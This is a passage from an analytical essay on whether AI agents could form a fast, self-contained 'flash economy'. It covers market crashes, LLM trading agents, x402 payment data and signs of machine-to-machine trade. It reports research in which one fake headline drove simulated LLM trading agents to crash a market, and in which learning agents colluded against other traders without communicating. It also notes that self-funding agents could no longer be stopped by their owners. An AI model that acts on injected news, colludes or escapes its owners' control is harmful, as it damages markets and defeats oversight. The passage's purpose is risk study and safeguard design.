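Later measurements support the claim that these events are fast, but not this explanation for them. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. Henrichs and colleagues applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines stock on one day in January, during a wave of forced buying. The gap between buying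 and selling prices widened before the events began, and most of the events occurred just after the main trading session opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the main cause is a brief shortage of offers, and that it matters little whether people or machines cancelled those offers.

In terms of the formula, the first sale was large compared with the few offers available, and g may have been small. The count of 18,520 therefore shows that prices often move too fast for anyone to react, but it doesn't show that machines reacting to each other caused most of the moves. Prices also don't reliably recover. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of the events had almost completely reversed after one trade, but fewer than 40% recovered fully within 100 trades.

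### 10 October 2025

Borrowing makes the feedback loop much stronger, and cryptocurrency exchanges let customers borrow heavily. A trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of a coin loses the whole $10 if the price falls by 10%. To protect the lender, the exchange's software automatically sells the coin before the price falls that far. This forced sale, called a liquidation, lowers the price further and triggers the liquidation of the next group of borrowers.

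On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell sharply. Within a day, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. It was the largest liquidation cascade on record. The $19 billion includes borrowed money, so the traders' own losses were smaller. Some exchanges could not find enough buyers for bankrupt traders' positions, so they forcibly closed profitable positions on the other side. Traders who held those positions to protect themselves against a fall lost that protection in the middle of the crash.

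Unlike the crash of 2010, this one began with a political announcement, but the exchanges' automatic rules triggered much of the $19 billion in coin sales that followed. Each exchange had a sound reason for its own rule. Bitcoin recovered part of its fall within hours, but that didn't help traders whose positions the software had already closed.

### Why recovery was possible

In all three of the large cases, losses grew faster than people could work out what was happening. The 2010 crash and the crypto cascade also show tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one place spreads to the next before anyone can separate them. A flash economy would share these features, which have already been observed in automated markets.

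The 2010 recovery depended on conditions that a flash economy might not provide. One was that the crash changed only prices. Procter & Gamble had the same factories, staff and customers at 3:00 as at 2:30, so investors had good reason to think its shares were cheap and to buy them. The five-second pause worked because such buyers existed and needed only a moment to place their orders.

The exchanges could also undo trades, because they had a record of each one, the buyers and sellers were identifiable firms under US law, and share trades then took three business days to settle. They cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices. Knight's loss was permanent because most of its trades had been made at plausible prices. No authority could cancel trades across all the crypto exchanges. Binance, the largest, instead compensated some customers for losses on a few coins whose prices had collapsed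 on its own platform.

None of these events gave machines lasting control of anything. Knight came closest to a change of control. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Eleven months after the faulty trading, Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, another electronic trading firm. Software had lost the money in 45 minutes, but people negotiated the merger over months, under ordinary company law, and ran the combined firm.

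When prices crash, investors lose money, so most of an exchange's customers support a halt in trading. An automatic halt also needs a measurable sign of trouble, such as a price that falls too far. Critch's flash economy would show no such sign for most of its first year, while the public is still gaining from it.

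## What changes when the traders are AI agents

The mutual fund's program in 2010 followed one fixed rule about trading volume, so anyone who knew the rule could have predicted its orders. An AI agent that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, instead receives a goal in words, such as growing a customer's savings without large losses. It then decides for itself what to read, what to buy and when to sell.

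*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) traces three generations of financial automation: fixed rules, machine learning that makes predictions, and agents that carry out the whole process from gathering information to placing an order. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 published designs for trading agents. These designs often divide the work among several agents in the roles of an investment firm's staff, such as analyst, researcher, manager and trader.

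An AI agent built on a language model usually needs seconds to reach a decision, while the older high-frequency trading programs need less than a millisecond. But agents can act on a press release, a rumour or an email from a stranger, and they can bargain in ordinary language, which Critch's DAOs have to do from the start. A false press release can therefore mislead them, though it would have had no effect on a program that only counted trades. Many agents also run on the same few models, because training a leading model costs far more than most trading firms can spend.

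### Common models and common errors

Independent mistakes mostly cancel out, as they did in the varied market that Johnson and colleagues modelled. If 400 agents each misjudge a share's value by about one unit, their errors typically add up to about 20 units if the mistakes are independent, and 400 if every agent makes the same mistake.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model the cases in between. Each AI investor in their market sees the true value of an asset plus two errors, one that all AI investors share and one of its own. The shared error has weight ρ, which runs from 0 (independent systems) to 1 (identical ones). They estimate ρ at about 0.6, which would give the 400 agents a combined error of about 240 units.

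A shared error makes prices noisier, but it doesn't by itself make a crash grow. For that, the model also needs feedback, in which AI predictions change the values they are meant to predict. For example, developers may retrain a system on prices that its own earlier forecasts helped to move. The strength of the whole loop is

r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of investors that use AI, β is the strength of the feedback, and λ′ is roughly how far an order moves the price. The loop multiplies extreme losses by 1 / (1 − r), so r plays the same role as g in the formula for crashes. The market becomes unstable as r approaches 1. Without feedback, β and r are both zero, and the loop doesn't amplify losses.

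Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. That is a serious cost for a bank but far from a runaway process, since losses would grow tenfold only if r reached 0.9. Two other parts of the model matter more for a flash economy. First, investment managers feel pressure to copy their peers, and a gradual rise in that pressure can suddenly push the market into near-universal use of AI. Second, people who rely on AI lose the skill to judge for themselves, so the market doesn't return to its earlier state when the pressure eases. That skill helped reverse the 2010 crash, when some buyers could still tell that shares were cheap.

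The evidence behind these estimates is thin. It comes from the holdings that 10,957 institutional managers reported to US regulators from 2013 to 2024. These reports are quarterly, so they can't show anything that happens within minutes, and much of the period predates trading agents. Meng and Chen inferred how many managers use AI from trends in how similar their holdings became, and they concede that their estimate of β doesn't establish cause. They found that the returns of AI-using institutions differed from each other about as much in crises as in calm periods, while the spread among other institutions' returns was 41% wider in crises. This is consistent with shared errors, though the sample contains few crises.

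The model also fits the record of crashes badly in one respect. As more investors use AI, their orders resemble each other, so dealers can partly predict them. This lowers λ′, which raises r. In the model, amplification is therefore strongest when each order moves the price least, but the 2010 crash worsened because each sale moved the price further.

Agents may also be more alike than their forecasts suggest. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, model an agent in two layers. The first turns market data into a set of features, and the second weighs the features to produce a forecast. Their main inequality limits how far two agents can disagree:

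difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in features

C₁ and C₂ are constants. If two firms build on the same underlying model, the last term shrinks and their forecasts can differ only through their weights. Both firms will miss whatever the shared features leave out. But their forecasts may still differ in a calm market, so a regulator who compared them then could wrongly conclude that they were independent.

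The rest of the model describes how this could turn into a crash. Each agent's position eventually settles at its forecast divided by the product of its risk aversion and the variance of recent prices. If a long calm halves the size of typical price swings, the variance falls to a quarter and the agent ends up holding four times as much, up to its borrowing limit. When a shock restores the old swings, agents with similar features all try to sell about three quarters of their holdings. The dealer who buys from them demands a bigger discount as unsold stock builds up. The danger is greatest when similar agents have built up large positions during a calm and the shock hits them all at once.

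Qiu and Han hypothesize that similar features make crashes worse. Their inequality limits how much agents can disagree but doesn't force them to agree. Their model also assumes that agents drift towards a common set of features, which is not a measurement of real trading firms. The model's agents don't read news or talk to each other.

Measurements on real language models show strong overlap. Wang and Saxena cite a test in which ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors, if every pair is equally correlated. They also cite a simulated market in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. More capable models acted more alike, so better models may not solve this problem.

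### One fake headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested what such overlap could do to a market. Two human experts first rated the 15 designs on whether an agent could foresee a crash, react to it, limit its losses and recover, and on how well it could resist attack. Twelve designs earned no credit on at least one of the first four measures. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer. No design both traced a news item's origin and checked the item against other sources before acting on it.

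Seven of the designs came with published code. None of it had a limit on losses or position size that was enforced outside the language model, and four of the seven releases lacked a component that their documentation described, such as a risk agent. The ratings involve judgement, and a language model that repeated the assessment disagreed with the experts on 53% of the individual judgements. The published code can't place real orders, so a broker that used it would have to write that part and could add limits there. But builders copy these designs, and the most popular has more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

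The researchers then gave three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, shares in a company and showed them news. All three sold everything after one fake headline. They did the same after reading a false press release from 2000 that had cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. People fell for that release too, so the result doesn't show that language models are unusually gullible. The main difference is that people read the news at different times and sell different amounts.

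In a simulated market, hundreds of agents then traded the way the three models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In the earlier formula, the headline made the first sale, S, very large.

A second experiment changed the feedback instead. It combined a crash the size of the one in 2010 with 400 agents that sold when prices fell, and used no attacker or false news. The agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. If the fall is proportional to total selling and g was 0.5 without the agents, they raised g to about 0.73.

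The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks didn't trigger in any of 300 headline runs. Under the real rule, a stock's price must stay at a set limit for 15 seconds before trading pauses, so a faster crash can fail to trigger it, which may explain the result. Two other safeguards removed both effects: an automatic freeze on orders that works without the language model, and fixed loss limits set outside the model. Both safeguards still worked under 15 variations of the market's settings.

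The experiment shows that ordinary agents with no shared plan can cause a crash when they read the same news and use similar models. It also shows that simple rules can stop this kind of crash if someone has installed them beforehand. The figure of 400 isn't a threshold for a real stock market, which has far more buyers and many kinds of trader.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running a similar test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) simulates a market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The banks will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on herding that could amplify a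 selloff. Project Logos was still under way in June 2026, and BIS had announced no findings. The comparison with rule-based managers should help to settle whether language models herd more than the programs they replace, which Wang and Saxena's simulation leaves open.

### Collusion without an agreement

Agents can also harm a market by learning to cooperate against other traders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that know something about an asset's true value and learn by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. Aggressive trading moves the price and uses up the advantage, so the group earns most if everyone holds back, though any one speculator could earn more by trading more aggressively. The speculators learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing, although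 they never communicated and nobody had told them to collude.

The researchers found two ways this happens. When there is little random trading, a program can tell from the price that another has traded too aggressively. The programs learn to respond by trading aggressively themselves for a while, which makes the initial aggression unprofitable. When there is a lot of random trading, the cause is a shared flaw in how the programs learn. A program that loses money on an aggressive strategy through bad luck drops the strategy for good. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and all profit from it.

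Dou and Goldstein's later work considers AI traders that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Economists have known since the 1990s how an informed trader can exploit such investors. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $110. Speculators buy until the price reaches $112. The rise attracts positive-feedback investors, who push the price to $118, and the speculators sell to them before it falls back. The speculators must overpay now to gain later, which a program that only looks one step ahead wouldn't do. The scheme also works better if they wait for each other, because one that sells early can end the rise.

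This result matters for the crash formula because trend-followers supply much of the feedback. A group of agents that profits from triggering their trades has a reason to start price rises and falls that news alone wouldn't cause. Each agent in the group may be working correctly and serving its owner well, at the expense of the owners on the other side of the trades.

Collusion and herding may need different remedies. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of trading program on hourly cryptocurrency prices: one that exploited price differences, one that manipulated the market, and one that followed the crowd. The crowd-followers caused the most frequent but shortest spells of market stress, while the manipulators caused the fewest and longest. Zheng concludes that regulators should write rules for particular behaviours rather than set a single limit on price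 swings. The study was a pilot with three coins, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

None of this work shows agents colluding in a real market. Programs that learn by trial and error need a great many rounds under stable conditions, which real markets seldom provide. A language model may need less practice because it has already read about such strategies, but the simulations above didn't use language models. Collusion would mainly transfer money from other investors to the agents' owners, which could help a DAO raise capital but wouldn't by itself give it control of anything.

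### The advantage of the first offer

Critch's argument depends on automated firms preferring fast partners. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft experiment, gives some evidence that they do. In a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, the customers' AI agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for what they chose. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers only when the search tool worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the number of options grew.

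All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding faster gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. The agents could have read dozens of offers in a moment, but they tended to accept an early one.

If this habit carried over to real trade, the first offer would win whether it arrived an hour or a tenth of a second before the next, so even a business that already answered almost instantly would gain by becoming slightly faster. A seller who had to ask a manager before quoting a price would hardly ever be first. Automated sellers would win on timing alone, even if buyers had no preference for them. Tomašev and colleagues expected competition to speed up haggling, and this bias would add to the pressure.

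However, this preference is weaker evidence for Critch's argument than it looks, because it came from a flaw in the models rather than any commercial benefit of speed, and it made customers worse off. Developers therefore have a reason to correct it, and a marketplace could remove it by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together. A closed loop of fast firms would be more robust if speed brought real savings, which the experiment didn't measure.

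*Project Swap* (2026) tested AI agents that bargained on behalf of real people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked employees in six offices to bring a book to give away. Each employee chatted briefly with Claude about their taste in reading, and an agent then tried to swap their book on a trading floor for one they would like. The company re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

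An owner can't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain harder, so every firm has a reason to buy the strongest model available. If this competition leads most firms to choose the same model, the overlap makes their shared errors dangerous.

The agents traded well but didn't know enough about their owners' preferences. When an agent had to say which of two books its owner would prefer, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Anthropic found that missing information about preferences explained most of the market's shortcomings. The stakes were low in this test, which relied on a five-minute chat about books. The same gap would matter more if an agent were buying land or companies, because it could bargain skilfully for something its owner doesn't want.

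### How far trading agents have spread

Few firms let agents trade freely. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published a survey of AI use. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Another 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey counted firms across financial services, so it doesn't measure how much agents trade.

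Traders at large investment firms also expect slow progress. St. Clair (2026) reported in November that they cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). At a conference in June, bond traders from firms including Wellington Management and T. Rowe Price said that a firm's duties to its clients must limit how far it automates (Barnes, 2026, *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*). Traders have an interest in believing that machines won't soon replace them, but these obstacles are real, and Critch's story leaves out this kind of friction.

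Small investors face fewer obstacles. Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood, a US broker for the general public, had more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much money the accounts hold, and many may be small. But these customers have no risk department to check their agents' orders, and thousands of them may choose the same model.

Statements by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, show how official thinking has changed. In May 2024, Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* explored how AI trading could threaten financial stability. He warned that "deep trading agents" might worsen price swings or collude in ways that are hard to detect (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets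 at that time. He named herding as a possible future risk and said the Bank's job was to watch whether use grew as expected (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

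These statements are compatible because in 2025 Hall was describing the present, while in 2024 and 2026 he was describing what agents could do. The November 2026 warning isn't evidence that agents had already destabilised a market, and much of it repeats his concerns from 2024. Similarly, his committee that month still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. It also noted that harm could arise even when each system works as its owner intended.

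The committee's reasons for concern had grown, though. In April it had said that firms weren't yet using agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, pointed to more sophisticated agents and recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, had given a similar warning in June about agents that react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Firms also may not be ready to stop an agent that goes wrong. In a survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

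## How much machines already buy from and sell to each other

Trading agents buy and sell shares and cryptocurrency, but a flash economy would also need machines that buy ordinary goods and services from each other. Several companies publish counts of such purchases, which are in the hundreds of millions. The counts are hard to interpret because people use "machine payment" to mean four different things.

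Software executes a payment when it sends money on terms a person has set, as a bank does with a standing order for rent. It decides a payment when it chooses what to buy or from whom, as an AI agent does when it picks a data supplier. A payment has software on both sides when the seller is automated too, so no person handles the sale. A payment serves no human demand when no person wants the product or anything it helps make. Alexander's two firms that trade steel for mining robots would make such payments if nobody else used their products.

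A payment can fit some of these descriptions but not others. When an agent books a flight on an airline's website, software decides on the purchase, executes it and handles the sale, but a person takes the trip. A closed loop of automated companies would need payments that fit all four descriptions. Most headline figures show only that software executed the payment. Dune, a data company, classifies every x402 payment as business-to-business commerce with "high" confidence, regardless of who made it.

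### How an x402 payment works

x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request, usually in a dollar-backed digital coin. It is the most widely used system built for AI agents' payments, and the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched it in May 2025. The name comes from a status code, 402 "Payment Required", that the engineers building the web set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. The coin is nearly always USDC, which a company called Circle issues.

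Suppose an agent wants some data that costs one cent. In the sequence Coinbase describes, the agent first requests the data. The seller's server replies that payment is required and gives the price, the address to pay and the kinds of payment it accepts. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent out of its wallet, which is an account on a blockchain, and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server sends the signature to be checked by a facilitator, a company that processes payments for sellers. The server then prepares the data and asks the facilitator to settle the payment by submitting the transfer to the blockchain. Once the facilitator confirms the transfer, the server delivers the data with a receipt.

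The buyer needs no card, no account with the seller and no human approval. The facilitator pays gas, the blockchain's fee for recording the transfer. Anyone can read the resulting record, which shows the two addresses, the amount and the time. It doesn't show who owns the addresses, what the seller delivered, or whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person started the purchase.

### Whether the money leaves the buyer's hands

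In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, to find out how many came from independent buyers. They identified 136.7 million payments from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average.

The raw count of payments may overstate real trade. Someone who owns two wallets can pay from one to the other and lose nothing, because the facilitator covers the gas. Public league tables rank services by number of payments, so the owner may gain from doing this millions of times. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all the counted payments cost about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each.

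Investigators of fake trading normally look for accounts that act around the clock, at regular intervals and in identical amounts, or that share one source of money. Honest AI agents do all of this too. They are programs, so they run day and night. A data seller charges them the same small price for every request, and a company that runs wallets for many customers' agents may fill all the wallets from one treasury. Detectors built for exchanges also look for odd prices, but a plain transfer of coins has no price to check.

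Where the money ends up can still reveal a dishonest seller, because an honest one has no reason to send its takings back to whoever funded its customers. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group of wallets, which they call value closure. They mapped the payments, the earlier transfers that funded the payers, and the later transfers that emptied the sellers' wallets. They grouped wallets that shared a funder that served hardly anyone else, or whose addresses had matching patterns that were very unlikely to arise by chance. They didn't group wallets merely because a large exchange had funded them all, since that would have treated thousands of strangers as one owner.

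They could then sort every payment into one of three groups. The averages below follow from their totals.

| Group | What the record shows | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 21.2% | 54.1% | 82 cents |
| Internal | Payer and seller were in one cluster, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% | 9 cents |
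| Unattributed | The seller was outside any cluster linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% | 63 cents |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds. The largest internal cluster had 337 wallets, and one funder put $40 or $50 in each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Ling and colleagues don't accuse the operator of fraud. A company that holds wallets for real customers might keep its internal accounts this way, but the payments still wouldn't be sales between independent parties.

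The 112 busiest paying wallets account for half of all payments, but when wallets are grouped into clusters by operator, the three busiest operators account for half.

Ling and colleagues conclude that independent demand was worth between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they couldn't prove fictitious, including all the internal payments. Without those, it falls to $12.8 million. The lower figure includes only unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure is more than a hundred times the lower because most of the unattributed money went to unidentified recipients, which may be private services or ordinary wallets. Even the lower figure may be too high, since a buyer and seller with no visible link may still have the same owner.

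### How much of it agents decide

A payment to an independent seller can still come from a simple script that buys the same thing every hour. In *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), Noah Hodge of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs tried to separate agents from such scripts. Hodge started with 198.9 million payments made on three blockchains since May 2025, which totaled $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. After Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained, about half the original total.

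Hodge then applied two tests to this remainder. The permissive test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months, and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payers that passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5% of the screened money, and those that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6%.

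These shares come to about $1.9 million and $154,000 over roughly 16 months, or 3.6% and 0.3% of the original $52.7 million. Hodge estimates the agents' spending in 2026 at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, about what one office worker earns.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an agent shops around and therefore pays varying amounts. Hodge concedes that an agent buying only from one supplier at a fixed price would look like a script. A script that pays for computing by the minute would send varying amounts, so it could pass the permissive test and be mistaken for an agent. The strict estimate is close to Ling and colleagues' lower figure of $188,000. The two estimates don't confirm each other, because Hodge tried to measure who decided on a payment, while Ling and colleagues measured whether the money reached someone independent.

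What agents buy suggests that most of these payments serve human demand, and neither estimate shows that they don't. Levine reports in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that most of the activity involves developers' tools, such as those that copy web pages for a cent per query or generate images. Some sales teams have agents that buy lists of possible customers for pennies. People want the results, and the tool companies that Levine names also accept card payments.

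### Why the counts disagree

Other counts give different totals and very different averages. Visa, working with the data company Artemis, removed known fake and test payments and found 109.6 million payments totalling $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted payments on Base over 30 days to early August.

| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average payment |
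|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | Since May 2025, known fake and test payments removed | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | 5.5 cents |

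Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, though its own totals give about 14 cents. An average is a poor guide here because most payments are very small, while a few large ones make up most of the value. The analysis company Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments on Base were below 10 cents, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). An earlier Chainalysis analysis found that payments of a dollar or more carried 95% of the value, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*.

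Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million by 23 June, and Jin and colleagues found another 11.6 million in one month that summer, so Chainalysis must have used a narrower definition or stopped counting early in the quarter.

Estimates of x402 payments depend on the definition used, because nothing on the blockchain marks a transfer as an x402 payment and people use the same kind of signed authorisation for other purposes. Ling and colleagues found $772 million on Base when they counted every such authorisation, and $42 billion when they counted every transfer sent by any address that had ever relayed one. Their figure of $44.1 million includes only authorisations relayed by known x402 facilitators. The data company Bitquery used a broader rule and found $2.59 billion for August alone, but all except $317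 million of that went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how fake payments are treated. Levine, who invests in crypto companies for the venture firm a16z crypto, compared three figures for the same 30 days in early 2026. The x402 project's website reported $24 million, the data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchains, and Artemis got $1.6 million after removing wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles. Ling and colleagues also took their main list of facilitators from Allium, so their total isn't an independent check on Allium's.

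### Older automation is far larger

Automated share trading is far larger by comparison. The mutual fund's sale in May 2010 was about 93 times as large as all the x402 payments Ling and colleagues found in 280 days. Programs were behind 92% of US share trading in 2019. If buyers and sellers had been matched at random, software would have been on both sides of about 85% of that trading. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) calls high-frequency trading one of the oldest examples of commerce between agents.

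Stock markets therefore show that machines can trade with each other on a vast scale without creating a flash economy. The programs trade claims on companies that mostly sell to people, and the profits go to investors who can spend them. The warning sign would be growth in the share of payments that serve no human demand, rather than simply a large share with software on both sides. Payments that serve no human demand are also the hardest of the four things to measure.

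### Real loops and fake ones

The steelmaker and the robot maker described earlier supply only each other. If one investor had set up both companies and their programs paid each other through x402, all the money would stay inside one cluster. The value-closure test would then class their trade as fictitious, although the companies really ship steel and robots. If two unrelated investors had founded the companies, the wallets would share no funder, and the test would leave the payments unattributed, along with purchases by independent customers. In both cases, someone who saw only the payments couldn't tell that the companies had stopped serving anyone else.

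An analyst who removes circular payments as noise could also remove the first traces of a self-contained machine economy. Ling and colleagues didn't make a mistake here, since they set out to find inflated figures, and they stress that a blockchain can't show whether a seller delivered anything.

To tell fake trade from a real loop, investigators would have to look at the goods, because fake trade only circulates money. A real loop uses ore and electricity, and a growing one ends each round with more machines than before. Delivery records, power use and site inspections would show whether this is happening.

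Charging a small fee can also help. It may be enough to stop a fake trader, who gains nothing from the exchange itself, whereas the steelmaker would pay it as long as the robots were worth it. Something close to this test happened on 1 January 2026, when the largest facilitator on Base began charging for each payment. The number of payments dropped by about 684,000 a day, the largest lasting fall in the 280 days. That suggests much of the trade wasn't worth even a tiny fee, but some large operators were closing down at about the same time, and Ling and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes.

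### Signs that a machine economy is forming

The number of payments is a poor measure of how much machines trade, since operators can generate payments almost for free. In the week of 17 August 2026, x402 carried 8.7 million transfers, up from fewer than a million a week in March, according to the newsletter Cryptopolitan. The transfers totaled $367,950, or about 4 cents each, and Hodge found no comparable rise in what agents spend.

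Registration counts are no more reliable. By May 2026, more than 170,000 agents had registered with ERC-8004, a public register on several blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three of these blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* and found that only 3% to 15% of entries had a valid description and a working address. Between 59% and 91% of the accounts that reviewed agents appeared to be coordinated, and a fake review cost less than a cent on two of the three blockchains. These findings also weaken Hodge's strict test, which accepts registration as evidence that a payer is an agent.

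Better signs would show who trades with whom, where the money comes from and what it buys.

| Sign | x402 payments so far | In a forming machine economy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way trade | Almost all money flows from buyers to a few hubs | Automated sellers buy from each other |
| Growth | More payments from fewer wallets | More independent buyers and sellers |
| Source of money | Wallets need repeated deposits | Wallets live on their own earnings |
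| Purchases | Mostly data and software tools | Materials, machines, energy and land |
| Daily rhythm | Independent services are busier at certain hours | Activity is steady day and night |

Ling and colleagues measured two-way trade on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means that every payment link runs in both directions. They got 0.025. They also found hardly any chains in which one wallet paid a second, which paid a third, and the 40 largest sellers had almost no customers in common. These results show that x402 isn't yet the kind of market the production web would require, in which machines supply each other. They don't prove that the payments are fake, because an ordinary shop and its customers would look much the same.

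Payments grew in late 2025, but fewer wallets made them. In October, 175,234 wallets made about 23 payments each. In December, only 46,791 wallets paid, averaging 920 payments each. Few sellers earned much. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these had just 811 distinct recipients between them, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón presents this as a sign that developers use agents for continuing work. It also suggests that the agents still depend on money from someone else. If agents covered their costs from their own sales, their owners could no longer stop them by withholding deposits.

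The daily rhythm of payments is a rough measure of human demand. Ling and colleagues scored how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with zero meaning the same rate at every hour. The typical score was 0.79 for customers of advertised services that had no link to a known operator, but 0.08 for the wallets behind fictitious payments. Independent demand apparently still follows people's waking hours. If independent customers' scores fell towards zero while their spending grew, fewer people might be behind the purchases. An agent with users in every time zone would also score low, so analysts would need to check this sign against the others.

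For a flash economy, the speed of any such change matters more than today's level. If agents spent $10,000 a month and their spending doubled every month, it would pass $1 billion a month in 17 months. No count so far shows growth anywhere near that fast. Hodge found that the number of agents rose in the spring of 2026 and then fell back, while their spending stayed small.

### What payment data miss

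x402 carries only one kind of agent purchase. Visa separates small payments between programs from the larger purchases that agents make for people, such as flights and subscriptions. It expects cards to remain a good fit for the larger ones. A card payment by an agent can look just like one by its owner, and no public blockchain records it.

Some small payments also leave no separate trace. Circle offers a service that collects many x402 authorisations and settles only the net amounts. If one company owes another $100 and is owed $99, the service transfers only $1. Netting therefore hides two-way trade, most completely when the trade is balanced, although such trade would be one of the clearest signs of a machine economy.

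Payments from company accounts are a larger gap in the data. When software at a manufacturer chooses a supplier and pays the invoice by bank transfer, the bank records an ordinary business payment. The whole production web story could happen this way, without any x402 payments. The low totals are therefore good evidence that agents spend little through x402, but weak evidence about how much of the economy's purchasing is already decided by software.

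Contracts matter even more for early warning, because companies often sign them long before most of the money moves. In Critch's story, the first evidence would be construction contracts, orders for machinery and applications for power connections. An analyst could find this evidence by asking who had authority to sign and whether a person at either company made the decision.

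## How fast ownership and control can change hands

A factory can change owners overnight without anything inside it moving, because ownership is a recorded claim. A register lists who holds a company's shares or a plot of land, courts enforce what it lists, and a computer can change an entry in a fraction of a second. Contracts can transfer control just as quickly, and a company may sell years of a mine's output before anyone digs. A flash economy could therefore acquire the right to use much of an industry long before it built anything of its own, but that right is worth something only while other people honour it.

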